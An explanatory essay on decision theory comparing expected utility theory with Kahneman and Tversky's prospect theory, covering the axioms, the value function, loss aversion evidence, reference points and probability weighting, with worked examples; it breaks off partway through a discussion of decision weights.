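# Prospect theory and expected utility: can a descriptive value function be reconciled with a normative utility function?

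## Expected utility and the three purposes of a theory of choice

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a consistent person chooses among options with uncertain outcomes. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published its central result, that anyone whose preferences obey four rules chooses as if maximising a weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people actually choose in the same situations. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, after finding that their respondents broke the rules of expected utility theory in regular ways. Both theories assign a number to each outcome, called "utility" in expected utility theory and "value" in prospect theory, and scholars still disagree about how the two numbers are related.

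Tversky, Kahneman and Howard Raiffa recur in that dispute. Tversky had been documenting inconsistent choices since the 1960s, such as preferring one gamble to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. He and Kahneman studied the errors people make in judging probabilities before proposing prospect theory. Raiffa, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Harvard, helped found decision analysis, the craft of advising people who face hard choices. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) traces his interest in advising people to an early job in operations research, which instilled "a blatant, prescriptive, advice-giving orientation".

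### Prospects and their expected utility

In both theories, people choose among prospects, which economists also call lotteries or gambles. A prospect, usually written (x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ), yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on up to xₙ, and the probabilities add up to 1. The chooser knows these probabilities, as with a fair coin. Most real decisions don't come with known probabilities, and later versions of expected utility theory derive the chooser's probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. But expected utility theory and prospect theory already conflict when the probabilities are known.

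Seventeenth-century mathematicians, including Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, judged a gamble by its expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a gamble for which this rule gives an absurd answer. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if it takes two tosses, $4 if it takes three, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play once. Gabriel Cramer and Bernoulli's cousin Daniel independently proposed averaging what the money is worth to the player instead of the money itself. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, calculates that the game is worth about $9 to a player who owns $50,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

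Write u(x) for the utility of outcome x. The expected utility of a prospect is then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and under the theory a person prefers whichever prospect has the higher total. For a small example, take a choice that Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, printed as a specimen of their questions: an even chance of 1,000 Israeli pounds or nothing, against 450 pounds for certain. (The median family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.) Suppose that for one respondent u(0) = 0, u(450) = 0.6 and u(1,000) = 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so this respondent takes the 450 pounds, even though the gamble pays 500 on average. Another respondent, with u(450) = 0.4, gambles. Neither has made a mistake. The theory permits caution and daring alike, so long as each person's choices hang together.

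### The axioms and the theorem

Why should anyone average utilities, rather than, say, look mainly at the worst that could happen? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer starts from preferences and contains no utilities at all. Let P, Q and R be prospects. P ≽ Q means that the person likes P at least as well as Q, P ≻ Q that the person strictly prefers P, and P ~ Q that the person is indifferent. The mixture αP + (1−α)R is a two-stage prospect that leads to P with probability α and to R otherwise. The four axioms are these:

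- Completeness: for any P and Q, either P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P. The person can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- Continuity: if P ≽ Q ≽ R, then for some probability α the person is indifferent between Q and the mixture αP + (1−α)R.
- Independence: if P ≻ Q, then αP + (1−α)R ≻ αQ + (1−α)R, for every R and every α above 0. The same holds with indifference in place of strict preference.

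A technical assumption goes with them: the person treats a two-stage prospect as equal to the one-stage prospect with the same final probabilities.

Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many philosophers do not regard completeness as a demand of reason. A rational person might, for example, be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence, known as the money pump. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, ending up with the original item and less money. Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death and another is a gain of $10, because it implies that a person would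 accept a small enough risk of death for the $10. But people who say they would refuse at any odds still take a small risk of death when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

Expected utility theory depends most on the independence axiom. Machina gives the usual argument for it in terms of a coin that lands heads with probability α. If it lands tails, you get R whatever you chose. If it lands heads, you face a choice between P and Q, and it seems only rational to choose as you would have without the coin. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom explicitly. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains that their 1944 theory assumes it implicitly. The theory mixes whole classes of equally good prospects, which makes sense only if one can replace a prospect inside a mixture with another that is equally good. Jacob Marschak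 and John Nash first published the condition explicitly, in 1950. Fishburn and Wakker hold that the techniques of decision analysis depend on independence, which matters because people's choices often violate it.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the axioms produce the formula. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. By continuity, some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, is exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, we can set u(Amsterdam) = 0, u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Now suppose the traveller is offered a 0.4 chance of Bangkok, a 0.2 chance of Cardiff and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, Bangkok can be replaced with its equivalent lottery without making the prospect better or worse for the traveller. The traveller then has a 0.2 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5 chance of Cardiff,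 and otherwise goes to Amsterdam. This chance of Cardiff equals the expected utility of the original prospect. Every prospect over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff, and by independence again the traveller prefers the larger chance.

The theorem generalises this. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person always ranks prospects by expected utility. The function is unique up to its origin and unit, so the only other functions that work are those of the form a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally have utilities 1, 4 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but Bangkok must be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and the numbers cannot be used to compare utilities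 between people. Two travellers may agree on every choice among these trips even though one would love Cardiff and the other would only dislike it less than the alternatives.

### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms do not define what an outcome is, so the letters can stand for sums of money, cities or states of health. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky make this point about outcomes with several dimensions in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), and add that few normative guidelines exist on which features of an outcome a chooser may legitimately count.

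Economists usually define an outcome, by convention, as the person's total wealth after the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky separated this convention from the rest of the theory by listing three tenets of expected utility theory as economists apply it to money. The first is the expectation formula. The second, which they called asset integration, is the final-wealth convention: someone with wealth w accepts a gamble if and only if the expected utility of w plus the possible payoffs exceeds u(w). So a person who owns 10,000 pounds should see the specimen question as a choice between an even chance of 11,000 or 10,000 and a certain 10,450. The third is risk aversion, the assumption that u is concave, so that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Within the theory, this amounts to preferring a sure sum to any gamble with the same expected value. They also noted that the utility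 function is not in principle limited to any particular class of consequences.

There is a case for the final-wealth convention. Bell and colleagues observe that $1,000 is the same amount whether it arrives as two payments of $500 or as a loss of $200 followed by a gain of $1,200. Instructors at Harvard Business School insisted on final asset positions to keep students from what the instructors regarded as a cognitive illusion, though Bell and colleagues were uneasy about forcing students to think one way when they felt another. The convention is also unnatural. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) point out that people ordinarily think of small outcomes as gains and losses, not as states of wealth, and prospect theory accordingly measures outcomes from a reference point. Someone who cares whether 10,450 pounds came about through a gain or a loss has departed from the convention but has not yet broken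 any of the four axioms, and showing that such a preference is irrational takes a further argument.

A second gap concerns what the utilities measure. In the holiday example, the figure of 3/4 came from comparing a city with a lottery, not from measuring how much the traveller would enjoy Bangkok. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli reasoned from the worth of money to the choice of gambles. The theorem instead starts with preferences among gambles and derives numbers that represent them, and it shows only that a consistent person behaves as if weighing up utilities. A concave u might therefore reflect a declining appetite for money, a dislike of risk, or both. Fishburn and Wakker note that economists have disagreed over whether these numbers measure strength of preference or are a new kind of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards the first reading, on the presumption that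 people value a lottery at the average desirability of its prizes. Anyone who thinks that risk itself matters to people will reject that presumption, so the reading cannot settle the dispute.

Bell and colleagues deny that people already have a complete utility function in their heads, a belief they call "a Platonic myth". In their account, an analyst starts by asking the client about a few simple hypothetical choices, finds inconsistencies even there, and invites the client to reconsider until the answers are consistent. The utility function gradually emerges from this process, and the client then needs what they call a leap of faith to let it guide a real decision. If they are right, an adviser cannot simply infer a person's true utilities from past behaviour.

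### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive analysis

Bell and colleagues distinguish three purposes of a theory of choice. Normative analysis concerns how an idealised, fully rational person would choose, without limited attention, shifting values or lingering regret. Descriptive analysis concerns how people do think and choose, and need not aim to improve their choices. Prescriptive analysis concerns what would help real people choose better, given the minds and emotions they have.

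Each kind of theory has its own test. A normative theory must be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice (theoretical adequacy). A descriptive theory must fit the choices researchers observe (empirical validity). A prescriptive analysis must help the people who use it decide better (pragmatic value). An objection to a theory in one role may therefore not apply to it in another.

Their example is stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if you can turn the second into the first by moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones. For instance, a 60 per cent chance of $100 dominates a 50 per cent chance of $100. Almost everyone accepts that one should never choose the dominated prospect, so a normative theory that allows it is unsatisfactory. Yet people sometimes choose dominated prospects. Machina describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which subjects assembled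 a gamble from two separate choices, one involving gains and the other losses, and some ended up with a dominated combination. A descriptive theory has to account for such choices, so ruling them out would be a defect. The prescriptive analyst's job is to find procedures that make them rarer.

Prescriptive work draws on descriptive and normative work but differs from both. Bell and colleagues imagine a Mr Johnson who cannot decide between two very different options, A and C. An analyst invents an option B, and Johnson easily judges that A is better than B and B is better than C. If he also accepts transitivity, he has a reason to choose A. He would not have reasoned this way unaided, so the method does not describe his behaviour, and no axiom of rationality requires him to invent B. A good analyst will check whether another invented option, D, would lead him just as easily to C, because the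 method may have led him to a preference he does not really have.

Expected utility theory has served in all three roles, and the boundaries between them have not always been clear. Kahneman and Tversky attacked it only as a model of actual behaviour, though economists at the time were also using it as a standard of rational choice. Machina observes that the coin-flip argument for independence, which is about how people ought to choose, did much to persuade economists that people do choose that way. Prospect theory was descriptive from the start, and its evidence consists of people's choices, which cannot by themselves show whether they are sensible.

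Bell and colleagues saw that someone committed to expected utility could take prospect theory as evidence of how badly people need guidance, while someone who trusts the judgement that evolution has given us could take it as evidence that expected utility is only of academic interest. They were inclined to treat incoherent answers about probabilities as errors and correct them. They were much less sure about incoherent answers about utilities, which might come from poor thinking but might also mean that the analyst had left out something the person had good reason to care about. That doubt is central to reconciling the two theories, because it bears on whether the value function that fits people's choices can also serve, perhaps after correction or with a fuller description of the outcomes, as the utility function by which they ought to choose.

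## The value function: gains and losses from a reference point

Prospect theory, like expected utility theory, uses a weighted sum, but it replaces the utility of each level of wealth with the value v(x) of a gain or loss x, and each probability with a decision weight. Using the probabilities themselves as the weights shows the effect of v alone.

The theory also divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, the chooser mentally represents the options, including which outcome counts as neither a gain nor a loss. In the evaluation phase, the chooser applies v to the options as represented. The final outcomes alone therefore do not determine their values.

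### The shape and the formula

Three properties define the value function. It values outcomes relative to a reference point, where v(0) = 0, so gains have positive values and losses negative ones. It is concave for gains and convex for losses, which makes it S-shaped. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. The economist Harry Markowitz had already measured outcomes from a reference point in 1952. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) do the same in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* but propose a different curve.

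The S-shape expresses diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point. Going from a gain of $100 to a gain of $200 feels like a bigger step than going from $1,100 to $1,200, and losses work the same way. This produces risk aversion for gains, as a concave utility function does, and risk seeking for losses. Someone who must either lose $100 for certain or take an even chance of losing $200 or nothing will prefer to gamble, because losing the second $100 hurts less than losing the first.

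The third property is loss aversion. The value function is steeper for losses than for gains of the same size, so v′(x) < v′(−x) for any gain x. A person with such a function turns down a coin toss to win or lose the same amount. Tversky and Kahneman made exceptions to the typical shape for ruinous losses and for amounts with special significance.

In 1979 the curve was only a sketch. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it a formula:

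v(x) = xᵅ for x ≥ 0,

v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵝ for x < 0.

Exponents below 1 produce the S-shape, and λ above 1 produces loss aversion. If α and β are equal, a loss of any size counts exactly λ times as much as a gain of the same size. If they differ, the ratio changes as the stakes grow, and λ alone no longer describes it. A power function suits people whose valuations scale with the stakes, so that doubling every payoff in a gamble also doubles the sure sum they find equally good. This was roughly true of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects.

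Those subjects were 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Over three one-hour sessions, a computer showed them 56 gambles that offered either no losses or no gains, and they chose between each gamble and each of seven sure amounts. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the sure sum that each student found as good as the gamble. Of eight further problems, six mixed gains with losses and two offered only gains. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With an exponent of 0.88, the value function curves only slightly, so the second $100 of a gain adds about 84 per cent as much value as the first.

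For a worked example, take a bet that Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, put to 506 Americans online. If a coin lands heads you win $200, and if it lands tails you lose $100. On average the bet pays $50. With the 1992 estimates, the win has a value of 200⁰·⁸⁸ ≈ 105.9 and the loss a value of −2.25 × 100⁰·⁸⁸ ≈ −129.5, so the bet is worth

0.5 × 105.9 − 0.5 × 129.5 ≈ −11.8.

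Refusing is worth 0, so a person with this value function refuses, as 75 per cent of the participants did. A utility function for wealth does not easily explain refusal at such small stakes. Someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, like the player in the coin-tossing game of 1728, would value the bet at almost its full expected value of $50.

The formula is only approximate. It implies that people would reject the bet until the prize reached about $251, whereas the median student in 1992 asked for $202 against a possible loss of $100. The median request was $61 against a loss of $25, $101 against $50 and $280 against $150. Tversky and Kahneman offered their parameters as a compact description of the data and relied more on the qualitative pattern, which is that people accept an even bet only when the prize is about twice the possible loss.

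### Two pairs of choices

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known evidence for the S-shape is a pair of questions from 1979 that differ only in sign. When respondents chose between a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000, 80 per cent took the sure gain, even though the gamble pays 3,200 on average. When the same amounts were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, even though it costs more on average. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect.

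An S-shaped curve pushes choices in both of these directions, but not quite far enough here. At an exponent of 0.88, the sure 3,000 has a value of about 1,148 and the gamble a value of 0.8 × 1,478 ≈ 1,183, so the curve alone slightly favours the gamble. It would favour the sure sum only if the exponent were below about 0.78. In prospect theory, decision weights make up the difference, because people give an 80 per cent chance less than 80 per cent of the weight they give to certainty.

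The reflection pair also does not prove that people value changes in wealth rather than final wealth. A single utility function over final wealth could fit both answers if it were concave above the respondent's present wealth and convex below it. Such a function would be odd, because the point where the curve changes shape would have to move whenever the person's wealth changed, but one pair of answers at one level of wealth cannot rule it out.

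In a 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to assume that they were $300 richer than today, and then to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance to gain $200 or nothing. Of these, 72 per cent chose the sure gain. They asked another 128 people to assume that they were $500 richer, and then to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance to lose $200 or nothing. This time 64 per cent chose the gamble. Once the initial $300 or $500 is included, both problems offer the same choice between being $400 richer for certain and having an even chance of being $300 or $500 richer.

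Let w be a respondent's wealth today. Anyone who cares only about final wealth compares u(w + 400) with ½u(w + 300) + ½u(w + 500) in both problems, so the sure option cannot be better in one and worse in the other, whatever the shape of u. Different people answered the two versions, so about the same share of each group should choose the sure option. The actual shares were 72 and 36 per cent. Additional questions showed that a $200 difference in initial wealth had little or no effect on choices, so the extra $200 in the second bonus does not explain the gap.

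The value function predicts the reversal if people treat the bonus as already theirs and measure gains and losses from there. In the gain version, the sure gain has the higher value, with v(100) ≈ 57.5 against ½v(200) ≈ 53.0. In the loss version, λ multiplies both numbers, and the gamble has the higher value, at −119.1 against −129.5 for the sure loss. Because λ multiplies both options, it doesn't affect the choice, so the pair is evidence for a reference point and for curvature on either side of it, whether or not people are loss averse.

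It also counts against the final-wealth convention, but not against the four axioms, because they do not specify whether a bonus followed by a loss is the same outcome as a smaller bonus followed by a gain.

The 1992 experiment contains a comparable test of loss aversion. In one problem, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger prize. The computer varied the larger prize until they found the two gambles equally attractive. The median prize was $112, so a possible loss $30 larger required a prize $62 larger. Another problem added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that no one could lose anything. Students compared an even chance of $50 or $120 with an even chance of $20 or a larger prize. The median prize was $149, so lowering the smaller payoff by $30 required raising the larger one by only $29. With a smooth utility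 function for wealth, adding $70 would hardly change this trade-off, but a value function with a kink at zero would produce the difference observed.

### How the findings have held up

The original samples were small and consisted mostly of students and university staff. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, scaling the amounts to local household incomes. The money was hypothetical, as it had been in 1979. The original argument rested on 13 contrasts between pairs of questions, and 12 of them replicated in the pooled data. But 77 per cent of the effects for single questions were smaller than the originals.

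The two findings that matter most for the value function replicated in every country. One is the 3,000/4,000 reflection pair. The other is the 1979 forerunner of the $300/$500 pair, in which people first receive 1,000 or 2,000 and then face the same final outcomes. Yet reflection was the weakest of the six effects overall, with a replication rate of 73 per cent across contrasts and countries. The contrast that failed in the pooled data compared a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 with a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. People divided almost evenly between these options for both gains and losses, so there was no clear preference to reflect. The other two reflection contrasts that failed in some countries involved chances of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent, where decision weights have a large influence. The failures therefore have more to do with small probabilities than with the shape of the value function.

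Ruggeri and colleagues also counted how many of their participants' paired choices each theory could explain. Prospect theory explained 91 per cent and expected utility theory about 44 per cent. This comparison is biased towards prospect theory, because any choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. It is fairer to compare the theories only on the choices that expected utility cannot explain. Of all the paired choices, 47 per cent departed from expected utility in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and 9 per cent fitted neither theory.

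Li and Feldman repeated the $300/$500 pair with a preregistered analysis plan. Of 250 people who imagined being $300 richer, 84 per cent took the sure gain. Of 254 who imagined being $500 richer, 56 per cent gambled to avoid the sure loss. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41, against 0.44 in the original. The shift between the two versions is about as large as in the original, but more of it now comes from caution over gains, and the 56 per cent who gambled over losses are barely distinguishable from an even split.

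Other data raise the same doubt about the loss side of the curve. In the 1992 study, all 25 students were mostly risk seeking when they faced at least an even chance of a loss. But *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that in a 2025 meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai and colleagues, 24 per cent of the estimated exponents for losses are 1 or more, which makes the curve straight or concave. For gains, 14 per cent of the exponents are 1 or more. Studies therefore usually find that the curve is convex for losses, but less reliably than they find that it is concave for gains.

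### How large is loss aversion?

The largest survey of the evidence supports Tversky and Kahneman's figure of about 2. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.820 to 2.102, and few features of the studies' designs were strongly related to the size of the estimate.

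The psychologist Eldad Yechiam disputes that reading. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) summarises a re-analysis of the same data by Yechiam and Zeif. In unordered lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, they found a λ of only 1.07, which is not significantly different from no loss aversion. The paper also cites a smaller meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, which estimated λ at 1.31 from 17 studies.

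The design of a study can affect how loss averse people appear. One common method offers people a series of bets with gains up to, say, $40 but losses only up to $20. If a participant judges each amount by its rank among those on offer, a $20 loss is the worst on the list and a $20 gain is middling, so the participant will look loss averse without weighing losses more heavily in general. Refusing a bet also usually means doing nothing. David Gal and Derek Rucker argue that a preference for leaving things as they are explains much of the evidence for loss aversion, and that losses do not generally outweigh gains. Ruggeri and colleagues concede that their replication cannot decide between these explanations. The objection has less force against the $300/$500 pair, where neither option amounts to doing nothing and λ plays no part.

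Measured loss aversion also depends on who takes part. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, using real payments. They offered one sample an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses a dollar on average. Under the 1992 formula, only someone with a λ below about 0.85 should accept it. Of the 1,000 people in that sample, 60 per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent of 437 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who had tried to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30 per cent of the general public to accept.

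A general taste for gambling does not explain the result, because only 39 per cent of the public preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. Chapman and colleagues also estimated λ for each person, using a questionnaire in which each question depended on earlier answers. Across three measurements, between 47 and 57 per cent of the public were loss tolerant, giving losses less weight than gains, compared with 16 to 32 per cent of the matching student samples. Some earlier studies could hardly have detected loss tolerance. For example, none of the 56 lotteries in a large survey with a median λ of 2.38 had a negative expected value.

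These results are hard to reconcile with the 75 per cent who refused Li and Feldman's coin toss, a bet with much better odds. The stakes there were ten or twenty times larger and the money was imaginary, and either difference might explain the refusals. The newer work does undermine the idea that a single λ of about 2 holds for people in general. An average near 2 describes the published studies, many of which used students, but is little guide to any particular person's λ. The newer work weakens the idea of a reference point less, since someone who gives losses less weight than gains still treats the two differently. Chapman and colleagues say that they are not challenging the key insights of prospect theory.

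### What fixes the reference point?

All these estimates assume that the researcher knows where the reference point is. Chapman and colleagues, like most experimenters, set it at no payment. But prospect theory has no rule for finding it. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the way a problem is presented influences how a person frames it, as do the person's own norms, habits and expectations. In 1992 they acknowledged that no formal theory of framing was available.

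The gap affects even the strongest evidence. The value function explains the $300/$500 pair only if people measure outcomes from their wealth after the bonus. If they measured from their wealth before the bonus, every outcome in both problems would be a gain of between $300 and $500. The curve is concave for gains, so the theory would predict the sure option both times. Tversky and Kahneman inferred the reference point from the wording and from the answers. That is reasonable after the fact, but a theory is much harder to refute if researchers can choose the reference point to fit the answers.

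The right reference point is not always obvious in advance. Li and Feldman also repeated a question in which people imagine that they have just won $30 and can then bet $9 on an even chance. If they count from before the win, they are choosing between a sure gain of $30 and an even chance of gaining $39 or $21, and the 1992 formula predicts that they will be almost indifferent. If they count from after the win, they face an even chance of gaining or losing $9, and loss aversion should lead them to refuse. In the original study, 70 per cent of the business students took the bet, compared with 28 per cent of the 504 people in the replication. Because prospect theory can fit either result by moving the reference point, it predicts neither.

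Later theorists have tried to supply a rule for setting the reference point. In the best-known attempt, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare outcomes with what they had recently expected. Under this rule, an employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and receives $3,000 experiences a loss of $2,000, while a colleague who expected nothing and also receives $3,000 experiences a gain of $3,000. If the reference point is the status quo, both experience a gain of $3,000. The three properties of v are compatible with either reference point.

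## Decision weights: how prospect theory treats probabilities

Some choices contradict expected utility theory whatever utility function is assumed. In that theory, raising the chance of a prize from 10 to 11 per cent adds as much expected utility as raising it from 99 to 100 per cent. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which people care far more about the second increase than the first. Kahneman and Tversky constructed several such pairs for their 1979 paper and concluded that people do not weight outcomes by their probabilities.

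### Three pairs of choices

In Problem 1 of that paper, respondents chose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The sure 2,400 was chosen by 82 per cent. Problem 2 removes a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. In this problem, 83 per cent chose the chance of 2,500.

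To see the conflict, set u(0) = 0 and u(2,500) = 1, which the theory allows because the origin and unit are arbitrary, and let u(2,400) = x. In Problem 1 the sure option is better exactly when

x > 0.33 + 0.66x, so 0.34x > 0.33, so x > 33/34.

In Problem 2 the 2,400 option is better exactly when

0.34x > 0.33, so x > 33/34.

The two conditions are the same, so no value of x fits the majority's answers. Someone whose x is above 33/34 (about 0.97) should choose the 2,400 option both times, and someone whose x is below that should choose the other option both times.

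These answers are stronger evidence against expected utility theory than the $300/$500 pair, which counted only against the final-wealth convention. The answers to Problems 1 and 2 contradict the independence axiom whether people think in terms of total wealth or gains. The derivation assumes only that receiving nothing is the same outcome in both problems, though some defenders of the theory have questioned this assumption.

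Experience with money does not remove the pattern. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman reported a test of 156 money managers, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index instead of on stated probabilities. The managers chose between $25,000 for certain and a gamble that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was higher. Sixty-eight per cent chose the certain $25,000. In a second problem, the options were the same except that both paid nothing if the change was below 30 points, and 77 per cent chose the gamble on $75,000. Fifty-three per cent chose the certain $25,000 in the first problem and the gamble in the second.

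Two further pairs from 1979 keep the prizes fixed and scale down their chances.

| Problem | Majority choice | Alternative | Size of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% |
| 7 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 73% |

Problem 4 divides both chances in Problem 3 by four. If u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000), as the answers to Problem 3 imply, then 0.25 × u(3,000) is more than 0.2 × u(4,000), and the majority in Problem 4 chose the wrong option under expected utility theory. Problems 7 and 8 conflict in the same way, because the smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect. In the 19-country replication, people split almost evenly on Problem 4, so the original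 65 per cent probably exaggerates the reversal. But most still took the sure 3,000 in Problem 3, and expected utility theory doesn't allow preferences to differ between the two problems.

Some researchers have tested the effect by asking people to value each gamble separately rather than choose between them. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) proves that this method can be biased against finding the effect, even if people's random departures from expected utility are equally likely in either direction. Under the same assumption, a suitable test based on pairs of choices is unbiased. In one set of valuation experiments, 10 of the 15 cases used probabilities in the range where the bias arises, so failing to find the effect there is weak evidence against it.

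### From probabilities to weights

In the 1979 version of prospect theory, an outcome's decision weight is a function w of its probability, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. A prospect that offers x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)v(x). The weight does not measure belief, so someone who knows that a coin is fair can still give each side a weight below one half.

The three pairs restrict the shape of w without requiring any particular formula for v. In Problem 1, preferring the sure option means that

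v(2,400) > w(0.66)v(2,400) + w(0.33)v(2,500),

which rearranges to [1 − w(0.66)]v(2,400) > w(0.33)v(2,500). In Problem 2, the majority preference means that w(0.33)v(2,500) > w(0.34)v(2,400). Put together, the two give 1 − w(0.66) > w(0.34), so the weights of two complementary chances add up to less than 1. Kahneman and Tversky called this property subcertainty. A certain outcome keeps its full weight, and an outcome that falls just short of certainty loses a disproportionate amount.

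Problems 3 and 4 imply that w(0.8)/w(1) is less than w(0.2)/w(0.25), although the probabilities in each pair have the same ratio, four to five. Scaling both probabilities down by the same factor therefore moves the ratio of their weights closer to one. Problem 8 extends this pattern to very small probabilities. Because v is concave for gains, v(3,000) is more than half of v(6,000), so choosing a 0.001 chance of 6,000 over a 0.002 chance of 3,000 requires w(0.001) to be more than half of w(0.002).

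The 1992 experiment with 25 graduate students also shows that people overweight small probabilities. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14. With a concave value function, $14 has at least 14 per cent of the value of $100, so the 5 per cent chance must have had a weight of at least 0.14. The median value of a 95 per cent chance of $100 was only $78. The same students found a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95 per cent chance as bad as losing $84.

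Tversky and Kahneman called the result a fourfold pattern. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern. The value function alone produces only half of it, since it implies risk aversion for all gains and risk seeking for all losses. Decision weights reverse both tendencies at low probabilities, so prospect theory can explain why one person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance.

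Tversky and Kahneman explained the shape of w by the same principle as the shape of v, diminishing sensitivity, but with two natural reference points, impossibility and certainty. A rise from 0 to 10 per cent, or from 90 to 100, therefore has more effect than a rise from 30 to 40. The curve is steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, like a reversed S. They fitted it with the formula

w(p) = pᵞ / (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ),

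where γ = 1 leaves probabilities unchanged and a lower γ bends the curve more. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.421 | 0.568 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.294 | 0.454 | 0.626 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

With these weights, the theory predicts the choice in Problem 3, which the value function alone got wrong by a small margin. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 has a weight of 0.607 and a total value of about 898, well below the 1,148 of the sure 3,000. In Problem 4 the order reverses, and the chance of the larger prize has a value of about 386, compared with 334 for the chance of the smaller.

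The formula wrongly predicts a slight preference in Problem 7 for the 45 per cent chance of 6,000, which 86 per cent of respondents rejected. Correcting this would require lowering the value function's exponent from 0.88 to below 0.85. Tversky and Kahneman recommended the formula only as a good approximation for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. They warned that when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, people may either greatly overweight a small chance or ignore it.

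### The trouble with weighting each probability separately

Two small chances can have more weight than one chance of their combined size, so dividing up a prospect can make it look better. A 10 per cent chance of $100 dominates a prospect that offers a 5 per cent chance of $100 and a 5 per cent chance of $99. But the 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.186, while the two 5 per cent chances have a combined weight of 0.263. Using the 1992 value function, the first prospect is worth about 10.7 and the second about 15.1.

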